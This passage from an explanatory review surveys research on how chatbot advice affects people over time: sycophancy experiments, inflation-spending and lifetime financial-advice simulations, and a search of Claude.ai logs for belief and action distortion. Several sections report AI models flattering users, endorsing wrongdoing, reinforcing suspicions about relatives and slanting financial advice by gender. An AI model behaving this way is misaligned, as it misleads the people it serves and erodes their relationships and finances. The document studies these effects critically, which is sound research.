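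Real people will not follow this formula closely. It assumes that the twentieth conversation is as effective as the first, but by then the arguments have probably become familiar and people have less room left to move on the scale. Growing trust could instead make later conversations more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or compound them, and they say future studies should test this.

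### What one flattering exchange does

The chatbots in those experiments argued against people's views. Ordinary assistants more often err by agreeing with a user, and they may do so in one conversation after another.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human replies did so 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The paper's main figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, appears to average these two gaps. If so, the 49% is in percentage points, and the models endorsed the user in almost nine out of ten general requests for advice. The rate excludes replies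 that took no clear position, and the researchers tested the models in 2025, so newer ones may differ.

The flattery can be hard to spot. In an example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model's response described this as unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants in the experiments rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective.

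Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own past. Participants in all three then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Sycophantic replies lowered this willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. They also made people surer they had been right, by 62%, 43% and 25% respectively.

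The effects are smallest where the conflict was real, which is the setting that matters most here. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 10% is therefore the difference between a flattering chatbot and a critical one. Some of it may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise than they would have been with no chatbot, in which case it overstates the effect of flattery.

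Fortune (2026) reports that people in the live experiment also wrote a letter to the other person in their conflict. Writing a letter for researchers is closer to an apology than ticking a box is, but the experiment doesn't show how many friendships people mended or lost in the following months.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested repeated exposure directly in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They recruited a sample of 1,400 American adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, each at least seven turns long.

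Participants chose from 16 prompts about doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where flattery could do harm. The sycophantic version supported their reasoning, the challenging one questioned it, and the neutral one set out several views without taking a side. A second call to the model removed any validating language from the neutral version. No version had any memory of earlier conversations.

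The researchers had named four primary outcomes in advance. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

| Primary outcome | Difference (Cohen's d) | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the chatbot over close friends and family as an adviser | 0.19 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | -0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |

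Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot did not measurably make people more arrogant or leave them feeling less understood by others, but it did affect whom they would ask for advice. They still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than the comparison group. This difference appeared early and lasted, so the effect seems to have levelled off rather than kept growing.

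People in the sycophantic group felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the weeks. They felt more understood than the neutral group from the start, and the feeling grew faster. Their mood after each session and their certainty in their views stayed flat or slipped a little. As in the British trial of a single conversation, general emotional well-being did not differ between users of the different chatbots.

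Satisfaction with real-life social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), the result that gave the paper its title. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed the satisfaction measure in advance as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcomes, three of which showed no effect. The comparison is also between two chatbots, so it doesn't establish that the sycophantic group was less satisfied than people who used no chatbot.

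The researchers think the flattering chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by humans than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the study did not randomly assign how understood people felt, and a bad month with friends could both narrow the gap and lower satisfaction.

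Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people to test another possible explanation, that flattery turned people against whoever they had been complaining about. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Cheng and colleagues. This may be because Cheng's team compared flattery with criticism instead of neutrality. The two teams also asked different questions, and a man can become less inclined to apologise to his brother without blaming him more.

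The trial's surveys recorded actions that participants took on the chatbot's advice, but the main article reports only their intentions to act. Those intentions were stronger in the sycophantic group than in the other two. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of other people, so participants were keener to act on suggestions that were arguably worse. Many of them probably did act, given the British trial's follow-up, but their intentions don't show how large the effect on their actions was.

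About 16% of people in the chatbot groups did not finish all 12 sessions, and 10% of the group without a chatbot missed one of its two surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout across conditions and no sign that the effects were concentrated in people with few friends or agreeable personalities.

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly saying that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Many users would therefore probably choose to keep using a sycophantic chatbot for much longer than three weeks. The trial's last survey came when the conversations ended, so it can't show whether satisfaction later recovered in people who stopped or fell further in people who went on to use a flattering chatbot on their own.

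## Money advice: a spending experiment and simulated lifetimes

The three-week flattery trial recorded people's intentions, which are easier to measure than their actions. Economists have instead checked whether people's spending changed after they talked to an AI, and have simulated a lifetime of following a chatbot's financial advice.

The data company J.D. Power surveyed 4,000 people about their finances and found that 40% had used AI to help manage their money in the previous three months, according to WXXI News' *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026). The largest group of these users was the one J.D. Power calls "overextended", people who might be a bit over budget and have some debt.

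### Five minutes about inflation

People who expect prices to rise often do surprisingly little about it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) suspected in *What Would Jeeves Do?* that these people don't know how to respond. Higher inflation could be a reason to buy a car now, pay down a mortgage or move savings out of the bank, and someone who can't tell which of these applies may do nothing.

In July 2026 the two economists recruited about 4,000 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each of them to one of four groups.

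| | No AI conversation | AI conversation of up to five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No inflation figures | Control group | Conversation only |
| Told actual past inflation | Information only | Information and conversation |

The conversation was meant to cover inflation and what it implied for the person's spending and saving. Most people asked about their household budget, and the AI generally told them to cut back. Afterwards, the researchers asked people about their beliefs, their spending plans, and how they would divide an imaginary windfall among different assets. They also measured actual spending, no more than about four months after the conversation, since they recruited people in July and the paper is dated 22 November.

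The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation translated into spending, both planned and actual. Economists call this link the pass-through: the change in spending that follows a one-point rise in expected inflation. The inflation figures move some people's expectations at random, which avoids the confounding in a simple comparison of people who already expect high or low inflation. To find out whether the AI altered the response, one can compare average spending across the four groups:

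(information and conversation - conversation only) - (information only - control)

As an invented example, suppose the figures raise expected inflation by one point whether or not people talk to the AI. People who don't talk to it respond by spending $30 more a month, perhaps to buy things before prices go up, while those who talk to it cut their spending by $20 a month. The change in spending is therefore $50 a month lower with the AI, even though both groups expect the same inflation.

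Cutting back may be right for a household that is running up credit card debt, but a family with spare cash and a failing washing machine could end up paying more for a new one next year. The experiment is good evidence that a short conversation can change what people do with their money, which is one step between a chatbot's answer and a later harm.

### What a survey of beliefs would have missed

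The conversation did little to change people's uncertainty, their explanations of inflation or their understanding of economic concepts. A researcher who measured only those things would have concluded that talking to the AI had almost no effect.

Most of the persuasion experiments described earlier measured how much people agreed with a statement, so they could have missed this kind of influence. How quickly agreement fades may also be a poor guide to how long a change in behaviour lasts. Someone who starts buying cheaper groceries after a conversation about inflation may keep doing it out of habit long after forgetting the conversation.

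However, Gorodnichenko and Heil asked people what they believed about the economy. People may well have formed a new belief about themselves, that they ought to spend less. Their spending plans did change, and a plan is close to that kind of belief. Studies should probably ask people what they plan to do and then check whether they did it, as well as asking what they think is true.

Advice doesn't always change behaviour, even when people like it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when real money was at stake. The task involved a charity, and advisers could share facts about it and suggest an amount. The results may differ because people already have a view on how generous they want to be, while many don't know what to do about inflation. If so, advice has the most influence when people are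 unsure what to do.

### How to simulate a lifetime of advice

Four months is short compared with the decades a pension lasts. Nobody has followed chatbot users for forty years, and by the time anyone could, the chatbot would be long gone. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated the forty years instead.

The researchers began by asking 1,000 American adults, broadly balanced by age, gender and income, to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. After the researchers removed answers that looked AI-generated or were too vague, 952 people remained. The descriptions averaged 43 words and each question averaged 27. Vereckey quotes a typical question in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*: "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently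 adding $25 a month after?"

The researchers then created 1,000 simulated people, who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each person goes through the same cycle every year. In one example from the paper, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 ($62,223 after tax) and has $24,380 in savings.

1. The computer picks a message at random from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status. Here it picks one from a 25-year-old who earns about $75,000, finds it hard to justify spending and wants to go out more.
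2. It replaces the respondent's age, income and savings in the message with the simulated person's, leaving the rest as written.
3. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer. It recommends an emergency fund, investing 15% to 25% of income in broad index funds, and paying $300 to $600 a month into an account called "FUN" that has to be spent.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into exact sums for the year. The simulated person spends $44,378, adds $5,400 to bonds and puts $12,445 into a diversified stock fund.
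5. The computer draws that year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random, based on American data. The person turns 27 with $43,310 and a pay rise, and the cycle starts again.

The $5,400 in the fourth step looks like a mistake. It is exactly twelve payments of $450, the midpoint of what GPT-5.2 suggested for the fun account, so GPT-5 Mini seems to have counted money for nights out as savings in bonds. If it did this often, the simulated people would save more than they were advised to. But Choukhmane and colleagues also ran a version without the translation step, giving GPT-5.2 all the person's details, and the advice was similar, so the mistake probably doesn't explain the main results.

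The advantage of a simulation is that it provides a counterfactual. The researchers can keep every pay rise, redundancy and market crash the same, change only the advice, and compare the same person's wealth at 60 in both cases.

### Where the advice would help

The researchers judged the advice by life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save. It assumes that a person wants to spread spending sensibly over a whole life. In its usual form, the person chooses spending c in each year t to make this sum as large as possible on average:

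Σ βᵗ × cₜ^(1-γ) / (1-γ)

Here β measures patience, or how much next year's enjoyment counts compared with this year's, and γ measures dislike of risk. According to the theory, most people should keep some emergency savings, own a broad mix of shares, and hold fewer shares later in life.

By that standard, GPT-5.2 does well. A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Among the simulated people who followed the advice every year, nearly all owned shares, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by the age of 30. They reached retirement with over $1 million. GPT-5.2 had them put most of their risky money into diversified funds. Assets like individual stocks or cryptocurrency made up only 2% to 3% of the wealth of those who held them.

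A single year of advice would have a much smaller effect. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied each person's own answer to their actual finances, the share owning stocks rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. Most of the benefit comes from following sound advice for decades, so it appears as slowly as many of the harms discussed so far.

These results also make the invented case of the woman who stopped paying into her pension look less typical. She stopped because a chatbot agreed with her, whereas GPT-5.2 usually recommends saving more. However, when a message mentioned financial hardship, the model recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower. That is sensible for someone who can't pay the rent, but a woman who only feels short of cash might describe herself in the same words and get the same advice.

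Mentions of inflation or recession had the opposite effect, raising the recommended saving rate by about 4 points. This fits the spending experiment, in which an AI tended to tell people to cut back when asked about inflation.

### Job loss, drifting portfolios and retirement

The simulated people do worse when they lose their jobs. GPT-5.2 is good at getting them to build an emergency fund, but much worse at telling them to use it. Their income falls by roughly half, and GPT-5.2 has them cut their spending by about the same proportion. In the life-cycle model, a person in that position barely cuts back, because they can draw on the fund.

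It also fails to rebalance. Suppose someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 50%. The portfolio is now 69% shares instead of 60%. To restore the original balance, they would have to sell $12,000 of shares and buy bonds with the money.

To measure this, the researchers compared the change that actually took place with the drift that market returns alone would cause. A slope of 0 means people's choices don't follow the drift, and a slope of 1 means they let all of it stand. The slope for GPT-5.2's advice was 1.01, compared with about 0.5 for real investors in an earlier study, probably because the advice covers where to put new savings and seldom mentions what people already own. Someone could follow this advice through twenty years of rising markets and not find out how much risk they had taken on until the next crash.

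The last problem is low spending in retirement. More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were 4% of savings or less, in line with a well-known rule of thumb. For example, a woman might retire at 65 with $1 million that grows by 3% a year after inflation. If she withdraws 4% of the balance each year, she gets $40,000 in the first year, her income slowly shrinks, and she still has about $755,000 at 90. Spending the money evenly until 90 would have given her about $57,400 a year.

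Whether she was harmed depends on what she wanted. She may have gone without holidays or heating for no reason, or she may have meant to leave the money to her children. The even plan would also be a disaster if she lived to 95, although nobody in the simulation lives that long.

Choukhmane and colleagues estimated how patient a person would have to be for GPT-5.2's advice to suit them perfectly. They got a β of 1.034, which means caring more about the future than the present. Compounded over 40 years, this would make enjoyment at 70 count 3.8 times as much as the same enjoyment at 30. They suggest that the advice may, in effect, set savings targets high because people usually fall short of them. If so, it would be more useful to a typical person than to someone who followed it exactly.

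More detailed prompts fix some of these faults. The researchers wrote one that included all the person's figures and told the chatbot to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. Estimated patience fell to a more believable 0.99, and spending dropped less after a job loss. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell from 98% to 9%. Rebalancing did not improve, with a slope of 1.00. But few people write prompts like this, and those who could are probably not the ones who most need help.

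### Who wrote the question

To see how much the wording matters, the researchers repeated the simulation with messages from one kind of person at a time. The simulated workers had the same luck with jobs and markets in each run, so only the messages and GPT-5.2's answers could cause a difference. These results are from the March version.

| Messages compared | Wealth at 60 | Amount saved | Share in risky assets |
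|---|---|---|---|
| Low financial literacy, compared with high | 4.1% lower | No detectable difference | 2.4 points lower |
| No earlier use of AI for financial advice, compared with some | 5.7% lower | 4.3% lower | No detectable difference |
| Women, compared with men | 4.1% lower | No detectable difference | 3.5 points lower |

MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) puts the gaps at nearly $50,000, $100,000 and $60,000. The percentage gaps are more reliable than these dollar figures. In dollars, the 95% ranges for literacy and gender both just include zero, but as a percentage, the range for gender is about 1% to 7%.

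The gender gap could come from what women ask or from how the model responds to them. To separate the two, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman." About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock funds came from the wording of the messages. The other third came from the label alone, with GPT-5.2 recommending more stock funds when the same message appeared to come from a man. Race labels made essentially no difference.

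Like the would-be bookkeeper with the sponsored course, a woman who received this advice would be unlikely to notice the slant. A researcher can easily test for this part of the problem by sending the same message again with one word changed and comparing the replies.

Deciding which answer was better is harder. Women live longer on average and face different risks at work. Taha Choukhmane, one of the paper's authors, told Vereckey that some differences in advice are justified, but that there are no agreed benchmarks for how advice should vary between groups. A chatbot could at least tell the user that it had taken her gender into account.

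### How half a percentage point grows

Holding 3.5 percentage points less of a portfolio in risky assets can reduce a person's wealth by about 4%. If stocks earn 6 percentage points a year more than bonds, this smaller holding lowers the overall return by about 0.2 points a year. Money saved steadily between the ages of 22 and 60 has been invested for a little under 20 years on average, and losing 0.2 points a year for 20 years comes to about 4%.

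A larger slant does more damage. Suppose a chatbot steers a saver towards a fund that charges half a percentage point more than an otherwise identical one, so that $10,000 grows at 4.5% a year instead of 5%.

| Years | At 5% | At 4.5% | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,500 | $10,450 | 0.5% |
| 10 | $16,289 | $15,530 | 4.7% |
| 20 | $26,533 | $24,117 | 9.1% |
| 30 | $43,219 | $37,453 | 13.3% |

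The shortfall after n years, as a share of what the saver would have had at 5%, is 1 - (1.045/1.05)ⁿ. After 30 years the saver is about $5,800 short, which is more than half of the original deposit, though the lower return never caused a bad year.

Real returns also vary from year to year, which hides the loss further. If their standard deviation is 15 points, a saver would need about 3,500 years of statements to estimate the fund's average return to within half a point. The saver could spot the difference almost at once by reading the charges or by comparing the two funds' returns, since the same market swings affect both, but only if they knew there was something to compare.

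There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 slants its advice in this way. It does name products that people haven't asked about. Vanguard's investment products appear in 7% of its answers and iShares in 3.4%, while fewer than 3% of the survey respondents named any specific fund or stock. Both brands are known for cheap index funds, so many savers would benefit. Naming products unasked would become a problem if a company paid to be named.

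### What real investors did

The simulated people follow all of GPT-5.2's advice every year for 68 years. Choukhmane and colleagues say their results show the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. In the British trial, three-quarters reported following the advice, but they had each had only one conversation.

Good advice could even do harm if people follow only part of it. GPT-5.2 typically tells people to build an emergency fund and then buy shares. Someone who buys the shares without building the fund may have to sell them at a loss to pay for a car repair.

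Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, used data from Mezzi, an American wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later trades. After people started using the assistant, their investment in index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks.

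Baldinger estimates that this reduced their return loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points a year. Return loss is the expected return people give up by holding too few different investments for the risk they take. For those with the least diversified portfolios, the improvement was 1.01 points. If the average gain lasted, it would compound as in the earlier example, but in the investor's favor. At 5.43% a year instead of 5%, $10,000 would grow to about $48,900 in 30 years, or 13% more.

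People chose when to start using the assistant, so the study is weaker than a randomised trial. Baldinger compared people who had started using it with people who had not, looking at how each group changed over the same period. This removes the effect of market movements and of lasting differences between investors, but it can't rule out that someone first decided to diversify and then opened the assistant for help. Mezzi's customers had also signed up to a wealth management platform, which few overextended households have done.

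A 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a company that sells access to professionals, was less encouraging. According to PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026), 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. This measures how many people blame a chatbot for a loss, which is not the same as how many were harmed. Some surely did get bad advice, but a person who bought a sensible index fund just before the market fell could also answer yes, and so could someone who would have lost more without the chatbot.

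### One model for life, and no debts

A simulated person who turned 22 in 2026 would still be asking GPT-5.2 for advice in 2093, whereas real users will have moved to another model within a year or two. So far, Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra have given advice broadly similar to GPT-5.2's, with estimated patience of 1.054 and 1.032. But results from three models released over a short period can't show what a chatbot will recommend in 2050. Frequent model changes might correct a slant in the advice before its effects compound, or they might give the saver a series of inconsistent plans.

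Each simulated person's message is also written by a different stranger every year, and GPT-5.2 answers it with no memory of the earlier ones. A real person obsessed with cryptocurrency at 30 may well still be asking about it at 40, but in the simulation the next year's message could come from someone cautious. The averages may be about right, but the simulation probably understates how badly the advice could turn out for people with unusual and persistent ideas.

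The simulated people cannot borrow, so the simulation can't test advice about credit card debt or mortgages. Yet "debt" was one of the most common words in the real messages. David Kendrick, a 53-year-old IT manager in Ohio, told WXXI News that he asked ChatGPT whether to use a pay rise to reduce his debts or put it in a retirement account. ChatGPT suggested the retirement account, and he took the advice. He may have done well if the interest on his debts was 4% a year, but he almost certainly didn't if it was 20%.

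Leaving out debt also makes the advice look too good in the comparison with real people. The researchers compared simulated people's savings with those reported by survey respondents of the same age. The respondents had spent years paying for cars, illnesses and divorces, which would have kept many of them poor even with excellent advice. WXXI News wrongly describes the study as comparing people who followed the advice with what would have happened if they hadn't.

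Finally, calling an outcome a benefit or a fault requires a view of what is good for the saver. Life-cycle theory supplies one, and few economists would disagree with its advice to own diversified funds or keep an emergency reserve. Its advice on how quickly a widow should spend her savings is much less clear. The same difficulty would arise if a developer used simulated outcomes to train a chatbot, or if a researcher used this year's saving rate as a surrogate outcome for comfort in old age. The researcher's measure would rate a 30% saving rate as excellent even if the saver were a young man who couldn't afford to see his friends.

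## Searching 1.5 million conversations for signs of later harm

Unlike the simulated savers, real users sometimes come back to complain about the advice they got, and a developer can find some of these complaints by searching its logs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that the chatbot was distorting what people believed, valued or did. Each of the most serious signs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A few users said they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but the researchers could not follow anyone beyond a single conversation.

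### Beliefs, values and actions

Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the others are at the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values.

The invented woman who quarrels with her brother could experience all three. If Claude tells her that he is jealous of her, which it cannot know, it may distort her picture of reality. If she asks whether she is wrong to be angry and accepts Claude's answer without working out what she thinks she owes him, Claude may distort her value judgments. If Claude writes a message cutting off contact with him and she sends it unchanged, her action may not reflect what she wants.

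A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates the potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

An autograder rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating for reality distortion means, for example, that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, and the user rarely objected. For action distortion, it means the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. That rating depends on how much people delegate, regardless of the quality of the advice. A man who lets Claude plan his whole week might be rated severe even if he is better off for it. The woman who asked one question about her pension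 would probably be rated mild or none.

### How the autograders worked

The sample came from one week, 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations that seemed to be ordinary tool use, such as fixing code. That left 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations, or about 7%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded these and wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour in each. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers read the summaries instead of the conversations, which protects users' privacy. The quotations in the summaries are illustrations and may not be anyone's exact words.

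The first step probably removed some of the conversations that matter most for long-delayed harm. Haiku had instructions to exclude factual questions and answers, including explanations and simple lookups, unless they showed a warning sign. It would quite possibly have excluded the man's passing question about whether home insurance covers flooding, and a question about what can replace chloride.

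To check Opus's grading, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Three scales covered the kinds of distortion, and four covered conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is a loose test, because a grader that always answered "mild" would pass it on everything except the severe cases.

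Checking 50 conversations also can't establish how often Opus raises a false alarm. Even if Opus graded all 50 correctly, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. A much lower rate would still matter because real cases are rare. Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations. If it had wrongly given that rating to just 1% of the 110,233 conversations it graded, about 1,100 of the 1,140 would be false alarms.

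In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the Haiku filter also wrongly threw out about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

### How often it happened

The researchers call a distortion "actualised" when the user's own messages show that it occurred. For reality distortion, the user has to say that a false belief has formed or deepened, or that they acted on it. For action distortion, the messages must show that the user did something because of Claude and regrets it.

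| What the autograder looked for | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Severe potential for value judgment distortion | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Severe potential for action distortion | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Actualised value judgment distortion | None found | |
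| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 5,600 |

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The overall rates therefore understate the potential for distortion when people ask for personal advice.

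Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. This assumes that the chatbot's users and answers resemble Claude's, but the researchers expect rates to differ considerably between companies.

### What users said they had done

In the reality distortion cases, Claude rarely invented claims. More often, it agreed too strongly with something the user already suspected, for instance that colleagues or relatives were secretly watching them. The user then built on that agreement, and in most of these groups the claims grew more extreme as the conversation went on.

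One group of conversations resembles the case of the estranged brother. Over roughly 40 to 200 exchanges, Claude described users' parents, partners or other relatives with words like "toxic" and "narcissistic", and many users decided to confront them or cut off contact. These real examples are better evidence than an invented case that such conversations happen. But some of those relatives may well have been abusive. Claude and the autograder had only the user's side of each story, so the autograder could not tell whether a break was needless or overdue.

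The clearest reports of regret came from about 50 conversations in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and family. According to the summary, users said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Several described being blocked or rejected, or making a conflict worse.

Another group of about 50 users had adopted beliefs that the autograder judged false, and appeared to have acted on them by ending relationships, sending accusations or preparing public statements. Most expressed no regret because they still held those beliefs.

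These are reports of harm or of risky actions, and nobody checked them outside the chat. They also describe short lags. Someone who regrets a text message as soon as they send it hasn't experienced a long-delayed harm, although the loss of the relationship may last for years.

### Why logs catch fast regret and miss slow regret

Regret appears in a log only if several things happen. The user has to notice the damage, connect it to the chatbot, go back to the same conversation and complain there. The share of regrets that reach the log is therefore

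P(notices) × P(connects it to the chatbot) × P(goes back) × P(complains)

where each probability applies to people who have passed the steps before it. Suppose 10,000 people send a drafted message that they regret by evening, and another 10,000 leave a pension scheme and are poorer for it at 67. With invented but plausible probabilities, the first group might give

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.108

and the second

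0.3 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00015

The log would then contain 1,080 complaints about messages and one or two about pensions, even though the two mistakes were equally common. Someone who read only the log would conclude that chatbots harm people's romances but not their pensions.

Even an angry pensioner would probably start a new chat to complain. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so the advice and the complaint would look like conversations with two unrelated people. For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actualised distortion as a probable lower bound. That is likely right for unreported harm, but not every recorded regret is a harm, since a person can regret sending an honest message that needed to be sent. The grading rules also count people who regret relying on Claude at all, whatever it told them.

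### How users rated the conversations

Users can rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 of them, in which about 80% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received positive ratings more often than average. So did conversations in which the user had actually adopted a false belief.

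Ratings fell well below average when users regretted something they had done because of Claude or regretted adopting its moral judgments. The autograder had found no cases of the second kind of regret in the December sample. Low ratings were almost inevitable in both cases because the autograder used the regret to identify those conversations. Ratings can therefore catch only harms that users already know about, which is also their weakness as a training signal. The comparison doesn't prove that people prefer distortion, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

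### The rise between 2024 and 2025

Among conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. Actualised reality distortion reached about 1% in August, then fell somewhat. These rates are not comparable with those in the table above, because people who click a rating button are not typical users.

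A change in who gives ratings could raise the share even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same. Suppose 0.5% of coding conversations and 8% of personal ones have the potential for distortion. If personal conversations grow from 30% to 50% of those that people rate, the overall share rises from 2.75% to 4.25%. Sharma and colleagues found that the share had also risen within the high-risk subjects, so a shift between subjects can't be the whole explanation.

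The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, whereas a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump. Users also disclosed more distress over time, perhaps because they had become more comfortable confiding in Claude. The researchers do not attribute the trend to any one cause.

### When praise seemed to cause doubt

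Researchers can easily mistake the reason a chatbot said something for a consequence of what it said. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) came close to making this mistake in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, which studied transcripts from an earlier trial. In that trial, young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, randomly assigned either to talk with GPT-4o or to answer nearly identical questions on a form. In the larger of two studies, the GPT-4o group ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than the form group.

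GPT-4o had instructions not to validate everything people said, but it praised or reassured them in about half of its turns. The share ranged from a quarter for some participants to almost three-quarters for others. Those who got more praise also reported more doubt about their careers. A researcher with only the transcripts and the final survey might have concluded that flattery undermines people's confidence in their plans.

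But the trial had also measured doubt at the start. GPT-4o gave more praise to people who were already doubtful, and the link disappeared once Nepal and colleagues accounted for this. An invented example shows how that can happen, assuming praise has no effect on anyone.

| Doubt at the start | Number who got a lot of praise | Number who got little praise | Average doubt at the end, in either case |
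|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Low | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The people who got a lot of praise end with an average doubt score of 50, while those who got little end with 40. This gap arises only because more of the first group were doubtful to begin with. Among people who started with the same level of doubt, the gap is zero.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that flattery did not cause the harm. That is a little strong for an analysis of 107 people who were not randomly assigned to more or less praise, because confounding can hide a real effect. GPT-4o praised people most often just after they had committed to something. If those people were already growing surer of their plans, that rise in confidence could have masked some harm from the praise.

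GPT-4o asked people about ten times on average to settle on a goal, obstacle, strategy or step, and the people it asked most often ended with the most doubt, even after adjusting for their initial doubt. An increase of one standard deviation in these requests was associated with about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt. This was the only one of 32 such associations to hold up, and no feature of the conversations predicted how people felt a month later.

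This link could have the same weakness as the one with praise. GPT-4o nearly always asked again when someone hesitated, so indecisive people would receive more requests, and they might also end up more doubtful for reasons unrelated to those requests. The initial questionnaire would capture only part of that indecision. Nepal and colleagues therefore describe pressure to decide as the best-supported explanation, but not a proven cause.

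### When heavy users did worse

How much people use a chatbot is even harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the 11 authors work at OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person a format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). But participants decided how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28.

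People who talked to ChatGPT longer were lonelier at the end of the month, spent less time with others, and were more emotionally dependent on it. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people had been at the start, which addresses the most obvious confounding, but that adjustment can't account for events during the month. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may well talk to ChatGPT more and also feel lonelier, without either causing the other.

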